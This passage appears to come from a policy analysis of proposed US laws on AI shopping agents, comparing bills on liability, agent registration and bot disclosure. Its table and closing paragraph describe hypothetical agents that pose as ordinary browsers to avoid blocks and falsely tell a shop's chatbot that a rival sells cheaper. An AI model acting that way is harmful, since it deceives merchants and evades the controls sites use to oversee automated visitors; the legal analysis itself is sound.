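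Other proposals would not change the CFAA. The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products, so people could bring product liability claims over them. The CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan proposed in October, would make it easier for outsiders to sue the companies that build AI (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). That could matter to a shop, which usually has no contract with the developer. Two House members, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, proposed security standards for agents in September (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). In the EU, by contrast, the European Commission in 2025 withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to prove fault when an AI system causes harm.

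### Which proposals conflict, and which reach lies to machines

Warner's bill and the Stealth Bot bill could both become law, since each would require agents to identify themselves, but they differ on what a site may do next. Amazon would have to admit a registered agent, while a smaller shop could read the agent's accurate user-agent string and block it. In the September 2026 test of 555 sites, declared bots couldn't read the home page at about a fifth of the merchants. Together, the two laws could therefore steer agents' purchases towards the largest platforms, even though one of the bills is meant to increase competition.

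Machines increasingly deal with other machines, so the table includes two lies that no human at the shop would see. In one, an agent poses as an ordinary browser. In the other, it falsely tells the shop's chatbot that a rival sells the headphones for $130.

| Proposal | Poses as an ordinary browser | Invents a rival's price |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation credentials | Caught only if the shop demands proof from every visitor | Not covered, because a credential proves authority and not truth |
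| AI AGENT Act | A large platform may refuse the agent if it is unregistered | A large platform may refuse the agent if it repeatedly facilitates fraud |
| Stealth Bot Prohibition Act | Covered, if it burdens the site or intentionally passes as human | Not covered |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Not covered, unless the disguise is part of a hack | Not covered |
| Law-following agents | Covered only if the disguise is itself unlawful | Covered, if the agent must meet the standard for a human buyer |

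Warner's draft could even encourage the agent to invent the price. The agent owes its duties to its user, and a lie that saves her $40 breaches none of them unless it foreseeably harms her, for instance by getting her account closed.
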